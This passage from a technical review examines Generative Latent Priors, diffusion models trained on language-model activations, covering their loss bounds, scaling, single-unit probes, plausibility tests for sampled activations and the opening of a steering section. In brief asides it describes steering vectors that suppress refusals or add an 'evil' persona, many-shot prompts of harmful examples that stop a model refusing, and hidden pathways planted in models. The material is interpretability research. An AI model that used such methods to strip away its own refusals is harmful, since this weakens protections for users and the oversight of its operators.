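and the average of this over $t$ is $\pi s/2$. The lowest possible loss is therefore $\pi/2$ times the average standard deviation across all principal directions. Standardisation fixes the average *variance* at 1, so the average standard deviation is at most 1, and it falls as the variance concentrates in fewer directions. For example, if a tenth of the directions have variance 9.1 and the rest have variance 0.1, the lowest possible loss is 0.92.

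A loss well below 1.57 shows that GLP has learned structure, but part or all of that structure could be correlations that a single Gaussian also captures. Applying the formula to the covariance of the host's real activations, then measuring how far GLP's loss falls below the result, would test this. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their loss figures alone don't show how much GLP improves on a Gaussian.

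### Architecture, data and cost

GLP's network is a stack of feedforward blocks modelled on the MLPs in Llama 3. Each block is a SwiGLU layer, in which one set of hidden values controls how much of another set gets through. In outline, a block computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(s(t) \odot W_1 x\big) \odot (W_2 x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + W_3\, a.$$

Here $x$ is GLP's own running vector and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(y) = y/(1+e^{-y})$ is close to zero when $y$ is very negative and close to $y$ when it is large and positive, so it acts as a gate. The learned scale $s(t)$ changes the gate's input depending on the time, and is the only part of a block specific to diffusion. The blocks have no attention, because each training example is a single activation with no neighbours.

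The running vector has twice as many entries as the host's activation, and the hidden vector $a$ has four times as many (8,192 and 16,384 for Llama 8B). In early experiments, Luo and colleagues found that the network had to be wide enough to produce good samples, as others had found with image representations. One plausible reason is that the velocity includes the noise in every dimension, so a narrow network would lose information it needs for its output.

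These models are large compared with their hosts. For Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues trained GLPs with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks, which have 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters respectively. The largest is roughly three times the size of its host. For Llama 8B, they trained one GLP with six blocks and 3.4 billion parameters.

Luo and colleagues sampled one billion training tokens from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. They ran the host on documents of up to 2,048 tokens and recorded the middle layer's residual stream at every token except the special one that marks the beginning. At two bytes per number, a billion Llama 8B activations take up about 8 terabytes, which would be awkward to store. They therefore ran two processes at once, one that filled a fixed-size buffer with new activations and another that trained GLP on them and then discarded them.

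Each GLP trained on every activation once, in batches of 4,096, for about 244,000 updates. All the models fitted on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the longest run took 5.6 days. Many academic groups have the hardware to do this, although each GLP covers only one layer of one host.

Luo and colleagues removed part of this restriction by training a single GLP on activations from all 16 layers of Llama 1B. To indicate which layer an activation came from, they encoded the layer's position as a vector of sines and cosines and added it to the vector that encodes $t$.

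Luo and colleagues then compared this multi-layer model with a GLP specialised for the middle layer. The multi-layer model's samples were somewhat less realistic, with a Fréchet distance from real activations of 0.66 against 0.55 (lower is better). This is a modest loss for a model that replaces sixteen, but the comparison covers only one layer, and they leave further study of the multi-layer version to future work.

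### How the loss falls with compute

Luo and colleagues measured training compute $C$ as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in GLP and $D$ is the number of activations it has seen. This is a standard estimate, which allows about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training example. They recorded the loss of the four Llama 1B models during training and fitted a curve to the lowest losses reached at each level of compute:

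$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\, C^{-0.169}.$$

The first term is the floor, which is the loss that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The second is the gap above the floor. To halve the gap, compute has to rise from $C_1$ to a value $C_2$ such that

$$\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)^{0.169} = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{1/0.169} \approx 2^{5.92} \approx 60.$$

Ten times as much compute would close about a third of the gap.

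The largest Llama 1B model used about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. At that point the formula gives a loss of 0.76, which is 0.24 above the floor of 0.52. Sixty times as much compute would bring the loss to about 0.64. That is enough compute to train a GLP with 26 billion parameters on 7.7 billion activations, which would take most of a year on one A100 at the speed of the longest run. No run has tested this prediction. The four models finished training at between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than a sevenfold range, although earlier points in training extend the fit to much smaller amounts. The floor is also an extrapolation, since no run came close to it.

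Luo and colleagues found that scores for steering and for one-unit probes, described below, improved with compute, closely tracking the fall in loss. The loss is therefore a convenient way to compare GLPs of the same design on the same activations. It isn't suitable for comparing GLPs across hosts or layers, because the lowest possible loss depends on the distribution being modelled. The fit also can't be used to work out how best to divide compute between parameters and data, since all four models trained on the same billion activations.

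*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, November 2026) provides a second set of measurements. It applies the method to two versions of ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. The smaller version has 8 million parameters and 320 numbers per activation, and the larger has 650 million parameters and 1,280 numbers per activation. Hinjos and Urcelay recorded activations at layer 4 of the smaller version and layer 18 of the larger, because earlier researchers had released SAEs for those layers.

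The training proteins came from UniRef50, a public database of protein sequences. Hinjos and Urcelay trained GLPs with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks on 100 million activations from each host. They repeated this with 500 million activations for the smaller host, which gave them eight models of that host.

All eight losses fell on one curve when plotted against $6ND$. For instance, a 24-block model trained on 100 million activations reached a loss of 0.924, while a 6-block model trained on 500 million reached 0.902 with slightly more compute. Within this range, total compute mattered more than how it was divided between model size and training data.

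The loss seems to fall more slowly with compute on protein activations than on Llama 1B activations, but by a factor of less than two. Hinjos and Urcelay report an exponent of about 0.056 for protein activations, compared with 0.169 for Llama 1B, but the two exponents measure different things. The Llama exponent describes how quickly the gap between the loss and a fitted floor shrinks. The protein runs covered too little compute to estimate a floor, and their losses give 0.056 only if the floor is set to zero. Treating the Llama formula the same way, over the same range of compute, gives an average exponent of about 0.096.

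### Meta-neurons and one-unit probes

GLP's hidden units may be informative because predicting the noise in an activation requires computing something about the activation. As a precedent, *Interpreting and Controlling Generative Models*, a UC Berkeley thesis, describes features from inside an image diffusion model that gave the best results at the time for matching corresponding parts of different pictures.

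Luo and colleagues' meta-neurons are the entries of the hidden vector $a$ in each block. Reading them takes a single run of GLP on the host's activation, with a little noise mixed in, usually at $t = 0.1$, so that the input resembles GLP's training inputs.

A meta-neuron differs from an SAE entry mainly in depth. An SAE's encoder has a single layer, whereas three earlier blocks process the activation before it reaches a meta-neuron in the fourth block, so the meta-neuron can respond to a curved or irregular region of activation space.

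To test whether single meta-neurons correspond to recognisable concepts, Luo and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks from earlier work on SAEs. The tasks cover general language understanding, geography, public figures, biology and mathematics. In each one, a classifier answers a question about a text, such as whether the athlete in it plays baseball, using only one number derived from the host's activation at the last token.

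For each task, Luo and colleagues kept the 512 units whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training examples. They fitted a logistic regression to each of these units separately, chose the unit with the highest AUROC on a validation set, and reported its AUROC on a separate test set. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

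They applied the same procedure to SAE entries, raw activation entries, and the hidden neurons of the host's MLP in that layer. They also fitted ordinary probes that could use all the units at once. The table gives the average test AUROC for both methods.

| Host and representation | Units available | Best single unit | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SAE | 16,384 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama 1B, raw activation | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
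| Llama 1B, raw MLP neurons | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, GLP | 196,608 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, SAE | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 8B, raw activation | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B, raw MLP neurons | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B, GLP | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Meta-neurons have the highest single-unit scores on both hosts, and raw MLP neurons come second. The SAEs score lower than the raw activations they are meant to clarify, though only slightly on Llama 8B. The result for MLP neurons fits later evidence that neurons are more readable than many researchers had thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in one Qwen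 model had a single dominant role.

GLP may score higher simply because it has more units to choose from. The separate test set prevents a lucky fit from inflating the score, but a larger pool is still more likely to contain a good unit. On Llama 1B, GLP has 12 times as many units as the SAE and 24 times as many as the host's MLP. Luo and colleagues argue that pool size doesn't predict the scores. On Llama 8B, GLP has fewer units than the SAE and still beats it by 0.11. Their argument is good for the SAE but weaker for the raw MLP neurons, because GLP has about seven times as many units as the 8B model's MLP and leads by only 0.05.

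The scaling results help somewhat. In those experiments, Luo and colleagues allowed only one candidate unit per block, so no GLP had more than 24 candidates. Scores still rose with compute and showed no sign of levelling off. The trend was clearest at $t = 0.5$, when half of the input is noise. Luo and colleagues suggest that noisier inputs separate good models from poor ones because the network must identify which concept is present before it can preserve it. A more direct test would be to run the same selection on an untrained GLP, which has just as many units but has learned nothing about activations.

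Luo and colleagues also report that the best meta-neurons for Llama 1B score higher than any raw unit in the larger Llama 8B, at 0.84 against 0.82. They see meta-neurons as an encouraging alternative to using a bigger language model to find interpretable units. However, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.81 to 0.87 and 0.80 to 0.85), so the comparison shows only that the two are about equally good.

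### What individual meta-neurons respond to

Luo and colleagues took the best unit for a task and searched a million tokens from about 16,000 FineWeb documents for the texts that activated it most. The best unit for the baseball task had an AUROC of 0.99, and its top three texts were about a Major League player from Curaçao, the winning run in a spring game and the baseball commissioner's views on steroids. This unit is in GLP's first block, so it is little more than a product of two linear functions of the activation. Across all the tasks, however, the best unit was most often in the middle of the network, much as in image diffusion models.

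Results were less clear for more abstract tasks. In one, which involved classifying whether one sentence contradicts another, the best unit scored 0.74. The texts that activate it most each set up an expectation and then reverse it, a pattern related to contradiction but broader. One begins by praising the colour yellow and then complains about yellow pollen on a driveway.

A similar task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Luo and colleagues' project page shows the texts that most strongly activate the unit that scored best on this task. They include an explanation of a bean-based diet, a list of definitions about soil treatment and a description of a Ninja Turtles fan site. These look more like definitions and introductions than logical consequences. A unit can score well on a labelled task by responding to something that often accompanies the label, so the task's name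 may not describe what the unit encodes.

### Concentration or new information?

GLP's advantage in the single-unit scores disappears when a probe can use every unit, as the last column of the table shows. GLP and the raw activation both score 0.94 on Llama 8B and 0.92 on Llama 1B.

GLP could hardly have done much better than that. A meta-neuron is computed from the activation plus random noise, so it can't add information about the text, only put what the activation already holds in a more convenient form. Luo and colleagues conclude that the host spreads each of these concepts across many entries and that GLP gathers each into a single unit. They consider the one-unit test more informative because it shows which methods are best at localising a concept.

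For someone who has labelled examples and wants an accurate detector, an ordinary probe fitted to the raw activations is the better choice. It scores 0.94 on Llama 8B, compared with 0.87 for the best single meta-neuron. Single meta-neurons would be more helpful for exploring a host model without knowing in advance what to look for. But these experiments used labels to choose which of the 98,304 meta-neurons to examine, so they don't show that a researcher without labels would find the same ones.

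A tie on all units also does not settle how GLP compares with an SAE. The SAE scores lower than GLP even when the probe can use every entry. The SAE may have lost information, or its information may just be harder for a probe to use. Hinjos and Urcelay examined this question more closely on proteins.

They fixed their list of concepts before running any probes and without looking at GLP's outputs. It contains 110 annotations from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. An annotation might record, for example, whether an amino acid belongs to a particular structural domain. They left out the identity of the amino acid, which is trivial to read from an activation. They also added ten numerical properties of whole proteins, including hydrophobicity, electric charge and molecular weight.

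For the annotations, they used nearly the same selection procedure as Luo and colleagues, with half the proteins for fitting and selection and the other half for the final score. To make the test stricter, they took the negative examples from the same proteins as the positive ones, so a unit couldn't score well just by detecting a type of protein. They also removed the evaluation proteins from GLP's training data, because almost all Swiss-Prot proteins also appear in UniRef50. The next table shows the average test AUROC of the best single unit on the 110 annotations.

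| Representation | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | ESM-2, 650 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GLP | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| SAE | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Raw MLP neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Raw activation | 0.833 | 0.872 |

The lead is small but consistent. On the smaller host, the best meta-neuron beat the best SAE entry on 104 of the 110 annotations and the best raw MLP neuron on 92. On the larger host, it beat them on 105 and 109, respectively. Results vary a good deal between concepts. For the globin domain, the part of haemoglobin-like proteins that holds oxygen, the meta-neuron scored 0.92 and the SAE entry 0.76 on the smaller host, but both scored about 0.99 on the larger one.

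For the ten numerical properties, probes were scored by the rank correlation between their predictions and the true values. On the smaller host, GLP averaged 0.67 and the SAE 0.60. On the larger host, the SAE averaged 0.57 and GLP 0.56, a difference well within the margin of error.

GLP again had more candidates to choose from. Hinjos and Urcelay read each meta-neuron at three noise levels and pooled the results. With 24 blocks of 1,280 hidden units, this gave about 92,000 candidates for the smaller host, nine times the SAE's 10,240 entries. They also used only AUROC and caution that the ranking might differ under the measure the SAE's developers prefer.

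They then ran two tests on the annotations where GLP had beaten the SAE. In one, they predicted the value of the winning meta-neuron from a weighted sum of all 10,240 SAE entries. For the typical meta-neuron, this explained 76 per cent of the variance on the smaller host and 73 per cent on the larger one, so most of what a meta-neuron measures is already present in the SAE in linear form. The remaining quarter might come from the added noise, nonlinear combinations of SAE entries or something the SAE misses, but this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

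The other test checked whether the remainder matters for recognising the concept. Hinjos and Urcelay gave a probe the 2, 5, 10 or 20 SAE entries whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples. With at most 20 entries, the probe matched the single meta-neuron on 94 of 104 annotations for the smaller host and 101 of 105 for the larger one. The entries that differ most individually need not be the best combination, so a better selection might have closed some of the remaining gaps.

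The gap was small in most of the exceptions. Each host had one annotation with a larger gap, but the annotation differed between hosts, so Hinjos and Urcelay saw no evidence of a concept that SAEs can't represent. They conclude that a meta-neuron's advantage is mostly that it encodes in one number what the SAE spreads over several entries.

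## Sampling: when a generated activation counts as plausible

A generated activation is a few thousand numbers, so people can't judge it by reading it, as they can a generated sentence. Researchers call a sample "plausible" or "on-manifold" if it lies where the host model's real activations lie. These words have at least four senses, and each needs a different test.

An activation is *reachable* if some prompt makes the host produce exactly that vector. It lies in a *dense* region if many real activations are close to it. A set of generated activations is *indistinguishable* from real ones if no trained classifier can separate the two sets. An activation is *functional* if the host's later layers process it as they would a real one. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, changing a real activation in the tenth decimal place almost certainly makes it unreachable,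 but it still does as well as the original on the other three tests.

### Reachable activations

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered activations are almost surely unreachable. They take a prompt $s$, add a steering vector at every position of one layer, and compare the result with the ordinary activation from another prompt $s'$. If $\Theta$ stands for the host's weights, the squared distance between the two is

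$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h_{s'}(\Theta) - \tilde h_s(\Theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde h_s$ is the steered activation and $h_{s'}$ the ordinary one. The prompt $s'$ reproduces the steered activation only if $g = 0$.

The proof relies on $g$ being real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which $g$ is positive, so it is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore give a match with probability zero. An earlier result about gradient descent lets them extend this to trained hosts.

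The theorem covers random steering vectors and difference-in-means vectors. An adversary could choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations at the next position would almost surely differ.

The proof assumes that the host's weights start from a continuous random distribution and go through finitely many training steps, and that its MLPs use a real-analytic activation function such as tanh or GELU, which excludes ReLU. For a difference in means, each set needs at least two prompts, the prompts must vary in length, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt of a set. Many chat formats break this last condition as written because they open every prompt with the same special token, though the proof appears to need only a weaker condition.

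The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but real hosts round their numbers. At 16 bits per number, a Llama 8B activation has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more 4,000-token prompts than possible activations, and some prompts must share an activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though their experiments gave the same result on a host compressed to 4-bit numbers.

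Reachability is an impossible goal for activation models, even without steering. The vocabulary is finite, so we could list every prompt in order of length. The reachable activations at a given layer therefore form a countable set. A distribution with a density gives probability zero to any single point, and so to any countable set. Samples from a Gaussian, a mixture of factor analysers or a normalising flow are therefore unreachable with probability one. So are GLP's samples, unless its network maps a whole region of noise to a single vector.

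Strictly speaking, the real distribution $p(h)$ has no density either, because all its probability lies on this countable set. An activation model smooths the distribution, so it can cover activations from text outside its training data.

The theorem doesn't give the distance from a steered activation to the nearest reachable one. To investigate this, Mishra and colleagues steered three hosts of about a billion parameters or fewer with two vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that adds an "evil" persona. They then used a search algorithm that tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one that reproduced the recorded activation. The search recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they chose the nearest token anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the host answered it as it does without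 steering.

This search covers only prompts of the original length. Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, which began with up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers. With enough examples, Llama 1B stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The steered activations therefore seem far from the reachable set, although some other long prompt might come close.

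No one could search all prompts this way, but the text-writing model of De Schamphelaere and colleagues may offer a practical way to test GLP's samples instead. Given an unseen real activation, the model writes text whose activations match the original better than the best match from a corpus search. We could give the model a GLP sample and see whether the match is as good as for real activations. This would compare only the activations' directions, because the model's training objective ignores their lengths.

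### Comparing means and covariances

Luo and colleagues' main check on GLP's samples is the Fréchet distance (FD), which compares a set of generated activations with a set of real ones. It uses only the mean and covariance of each set. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) writes out the formula for vectors inside a network:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

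The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In one dimension, the formula becomes $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. FD is zero when the means and covariances are equal.

Two finite samples from the same distribution always differ, so even two sets of real activations have a positive FD. Luo and colleagues measured this baseline by comparing training activations with validation activations. They also compared 50,000 GLP samples with 50,000 training activations, taking one token per document. Finally, they scored SAE reconstructions, which start from real activations, whereas GLP samples start from pure noise.

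FD also grows with the width of the activation, so the raw scores for Llama 1B and Llama 8B aren't comparable. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* therefore divides each score by the floor for that host. The last column below shows Luo and colleagues' results divided in the same way.

| Host and activations | FD | FD ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, real (floor) | 0.22 | 1.0 |
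| Llama 1B, GLP with 24 blocks | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Llama 1B, GLP with 3 blocks | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Llama 1B, SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 9.0 |
| Llama 8B, real (floor) | 2.60 | 1.0 |
| Llama 8B, GLP with 6 blocks | 5.93 | 2.3 |
| Llama 8B, SAE reconstructions | 6.91 | 2.7 |

GLP does better than the SAE on both hosts, but only slightly on Llama 8B. Larger GLPs also do better than smaller ones, both here and on protein activations.

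The evaluation lacks a comparison with a single Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted to plenty of real activations would match their mean and covariance almost exactly, so its samples would score near the floor, at about 0.22 on Llama 1B and 2.60 on Llama 8B. These scores are better than any GLP's. The Gaussian would get them even if the activations formed clusters and many of its samples fell in the gaps. In the earlier example with two clusters, the fitted Gaussian's FD is exactly zero.

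FD measures only errors in the mean and covariance, so it can't show that GLP has learned anything beyond what a Gaussian captures. GLP still has some of these errors. FD also can't detect copying. A model that replayed stored training activations would score at or below the floor, because the reference set also comes from the training data. GLP was trained on each activation only once, so it probably hasn't memorised many, but using a reference set of unseen activations would rule this out.

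FD also depends on the features used to compute it. For images, these features are a network's outputs for each picture. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the image generator BAR-L scores 1.01 with features from the Inception network, better than the 1.68 for real validation images. With features from CLIP, another image network, BAR-L scores 33.5, worse than the 5.6 for real images. A similar check for GLP would be to feed its samples into the host and compute FD at a later layer. The layers in between are nonlinear, so differences that don't affect the mean or covariance at one layer could affect them at the next.

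Luo and colleagues also plotted real and generated Llama 8B activations along their top two principal components. Samples made with very few denoising steps covered only part of the cloud of real activations, but with about 20 or more steps the two clouds looked alike. A plot can reveal clusters and curves that FD misses. However, this one shows only two of 4,096 directions, and SAE reconstructions look just as realistic on it.

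### The host-loss test

Luo and colleagues also tested how well the host works with GLP's output. They mixed each real activation with an equal amount of noise ($t = 0.5$), had GLP remove the noise in 20 steps, and put the result back into the host. They did this at every token except special ones, on 2,048 web texts of up to 128 tokens. The score is the resulting increase in the host's next-token prediction loss.

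On Llama 8B, the loss rose by 0.0513 with GLP and by 0.1976 with the SAE. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit, perplexity rose by about 5 per cent and 22 per cent. Luo and colleagues then applied the same GLP and SAE to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, which had not been used to train either. The loss rose by 0.0860 with GLP and by 0.2224 with the SAE, so GLP still did much better, although its increase was two-thirds larger than before.

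This tests reconstruction, so a method that returned every activation unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. The score therefore depends on how much information about the original activation a method keeps. An SAE limits that information by allowing only a few active entries, and GLP limits it with noise.

We can calculate the limit for GLP. At $t = 0.5$, the standardised activation and the noise each contribute a variance of 0.25 to the mixture, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives the most information that can get through per dimension:

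$$\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + 1) = \tfrac12 \text{ bit}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this adds up to 2,048 bits. Specifying one token from Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so 2,048 bits would be enough to specify the last 120 tokens of the text.

Now consider a sparse code. The SAE for Llama 8B has 131,072 entries. If 50 of them are active, then

$$\log_2 \binom{131{,}072}{50} \approx 636 \text{ bits}$$

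will specify which ones. The strength of each active entry is a real number with no fixed size in bits, but 5 bits apiece would bring the total to about 890. On these assumptions, the noise could let through more than twice as much information as the SAE, which might explain much of GLP's advantage.

But 2,048 bits is an upper limit, and correlations between entries lower the actual figure. In the earlier Gaussian example, where a tenth of the principal directions have variance 9.1 and the rest 0.1, applying the formula to each direction and summing gives about 940 bits, close to the figure for the sparse code. Luo and colleagues don't report how much information either method passes, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from GLP fitting the distribution better.

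A fairer test would vary both the noise level and the number of active SAE entries, then compare the two methods where they pass similar amounts of information. Repeating the test with a fitted Gaussian in place of GLP would also help, since a Gaussian can remove noise too. The difference between GLP's score and the Gaussian's would show what the diffusion model adds.

### Classifier two-sample tests

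A classifier can use any difference between real and generated activations, including differences that FD misses. We collect equal numbers of both, train the classifier to tell them apart, and measure its AUROC on held-out activations. An AUROC near 1 means the samples are easy to recognise as fake. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review for physicists, points out that a score near 0.5 can mean either that the samples are good or that the classifier has failed to learn the difference.

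In the two-cluster example, the best possible classifier would be right about 79 per cent of the time, even though the FD is zero. A linear classifier would do no better than guessing, because both distributions are symmetrical around the same mean. The classifier should therefore be a nonlinear network, tested first on a case where the answer is known, such as telling real activations from Gaussian samples.

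The classifier also shows where an activation model goes wrong. If $C(h)$ is a well-trained classifier's estimate of the probability that $h$ is real, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}(h)}{p_{\text{generated}}(h)} \approx \frac{C(h)}{1 - C(h)}.$$

The model produces too few activations where this ratio is far above 1, and too many where it is far below 1. For GLP, we could look up the texts that produced the real activations with the highest ratios. These might be mostly computer code, for instance, or text in a rare language.

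Diefenbacher and colleagues also describe the maximum mean discrepancy, which needs no trained classifier. It uses a measure of similarity between two vectors to check whether activations are more similar within the real and generated sets than across them. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, we shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recompute the statistic each time. If the original value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

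No activation model will match the host perfectly. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that any statistical test will detect a difference given enough samples, so the practical aim is to learn how large the differences are and where they occur. Luo and colleagues describe GLP's samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, but they base this on FD and the two-component plots and don't report a classifier test.

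### How the host processes an activation

The last sense of "plausible" concerns what happens after the activation enters the host. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied this by moving from one real activation $A$ to another, $B$, in 50 steps and measuring how far the final layer's output shifted. Giglemiani and colleagues ran a similar stepping experiment on GPT-2.

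For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed almost constant near $A$, jumped somewhere in the middle, and stayed almost constant again near $B$. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which small changes to the activation have little effect on the output. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. When two prompts differed only in their last word, and those words had similar meanings, such as "mist" and "dust", the output of a small model changed gradually, which they interpret as movement within one region.

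This suggests testing generated activations by nudging each one in random directions and checking whether the model's output stays as steady as it does around real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues also ran this test, and the output was steadiest around real activations. It was more sensitive to nudges around random combinations of SAE entries than around Gaussian samples, and preserving the angles between entries only reduced that sensitivity to about the Gaussian level.

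GLP's samples could go through the same test, but the layer needs some care because Janiak and colleagues worked mostly just after the first layer, while GLP models the middle one. In one model they also tried the seventh layer, where the jump was smoother but still clear. They saw similar patterns in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The host model's output can stay the same even when the model isn't computing normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an edited activation can produce the expected output through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that no real input activates.

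In the simplest example, each activation is four numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, that feed into three ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. Real activations of class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those of class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The network chooses class A whenever any unit outputs a positive number. The input to the third unit is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$, which is never positive for the four real activations, so this unit outputs zero for all of them.

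The difference in means between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit now has an input of 0.5 and is the only unit that becomes active. The network switches to class A, as intended, but by a route it never uses on real inputs.

Other departures from the real distribution are harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix $W$, then adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ does not change that layer's output. Grant and colleagues found that steering with a difference in means, SAE reconstruction and DAS all move activations away from the real distribution. They stress that this need not invalidate the results, because whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

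Measuring how far an edited activation lies from real ones may not reveal the harmful cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and turned on only when an edit pushed later activity beyond its usual range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which edits had produced the right answer only because of one.

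They then checked whether these edits left activations further from real ones than other successful edits did. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest real activation had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the type of pathway. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the edits that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to real activations than the other edits did. Across both tasks, the AUROC for this distance never exceeded 0.62.

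Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within its range on real prompts that lead to the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This measure identified the planted cases with an AUROC of at least 0.82 when individual neurons were outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

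Planted pathways may be more common in this experiment than natural ones are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30 per cent on one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when DAS was barred from using the directions known to carry the answer.

Liu and Chen didn't test GLP, but they point out that it too assesses an activation only at the edited layer. A fuller test would insert GLP's outputs into the host model and compare the activity of later neurons with their activity on real text. It should also cover varied contexts, because Grant and colleagues show that an edit can look harmless in one context and change the output in another.

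### Uses for sampled activations

Luo and colleagues generate activations from scratch only to check GLP's quality. The practical uses of such samples are therefore still proposals.

One use of generated activations is to supply replacement values for ablation experiments, in which researchers replace all or part of an activation to see whether the host's output depends on it. Zeros and averages are convenient replacements, but the host may never produce them on real text. Liu and Chen mention two more careful methods. Causal scrubbing takes replacements from the host's runs on other inputs, and optimal ablation uses the value that distorts the host's behaviour least.

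Replacement activations recorded on other inputs are hard for GLP to improve on. A recorded activation is reachable and comes from the right distribution by definition, and recording it takes one run of the host. A GLP sample can at best be equally realistic, and generating it takes many runs of a network that may be larger than the host.

A generative model would be more useful when no recorded activation fits the experiment. Suppose we want to keep the part of an activation that encodes a country and replace everything else with something realistic. We would need samples from the distribution of activations that share this part, and a collection of recorded activations is unlikely to contain an exact match. GLP can't draw such samples as it stands, because it is unconditional.

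Grant and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They averaged real activations that share the desired properties and trained the edit to land near that average. In a small artificial task, this cut the distance between edited and real activations from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. But an average can itself fall in a gap between clusters, which a good conditional sampler would avoid.

A second possible use is to study how the host reacts to realistic changes. If we add a little noise to a real activation and remove it with GLP, we get a slightly different activation that should still be realistic. Repeating this gives many such neighbours. Random perturbations and straight lines between activations don't guarantee realistic results, so the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found may occur partly because the midpoint between two real activations is unusual. Moving between the same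 activations through realistic intermediate points would test this.

Both uses are limited because GLP models each token's activation separately, whereas neighbouring activations in a real text have to be consistent with each other. For example, GLP might generate an ordinary activation for "bank" in the financial sense. If we insert it into a text about rivers, the host receives a combination of activations that it would rarely or never produce itself, and tests on single activations can't detect the mismatch.

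Sampling each position in a sequence independently would be even worse, like writing a sentence by drawing each word separately from a dictionary. The host-loss test mostly avoids this problem because every reconstruction starts from the real activation at that position. To generate realistic sequences, an activation model would have to account for neighbouring positions, and the classifier used to test it would need to take several positions as input together.

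## Steering: moving an edited activation back towards the learned distribution

Strong steering can badly degrade the host model's text, and Luo and colleagues use GLP's correction to limit the damage. The correction also changes the strength of the edit, so a fair test has to separate the effect of repairing the activation from the effect of weakening the edit.

### Why strong steering damages text

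*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on four language models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. When steering succeeded in adding a concept to the text, the text became much less fluent and followed the prompt less well, partly because it repeated itself.

One explanation for this doesn't involve unusual activations at all. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified transformer whose token scores are a linear function of the activation. With a difference-in-means vector, their assumptions imply that steering changes the probability of each token $z$ as follows:

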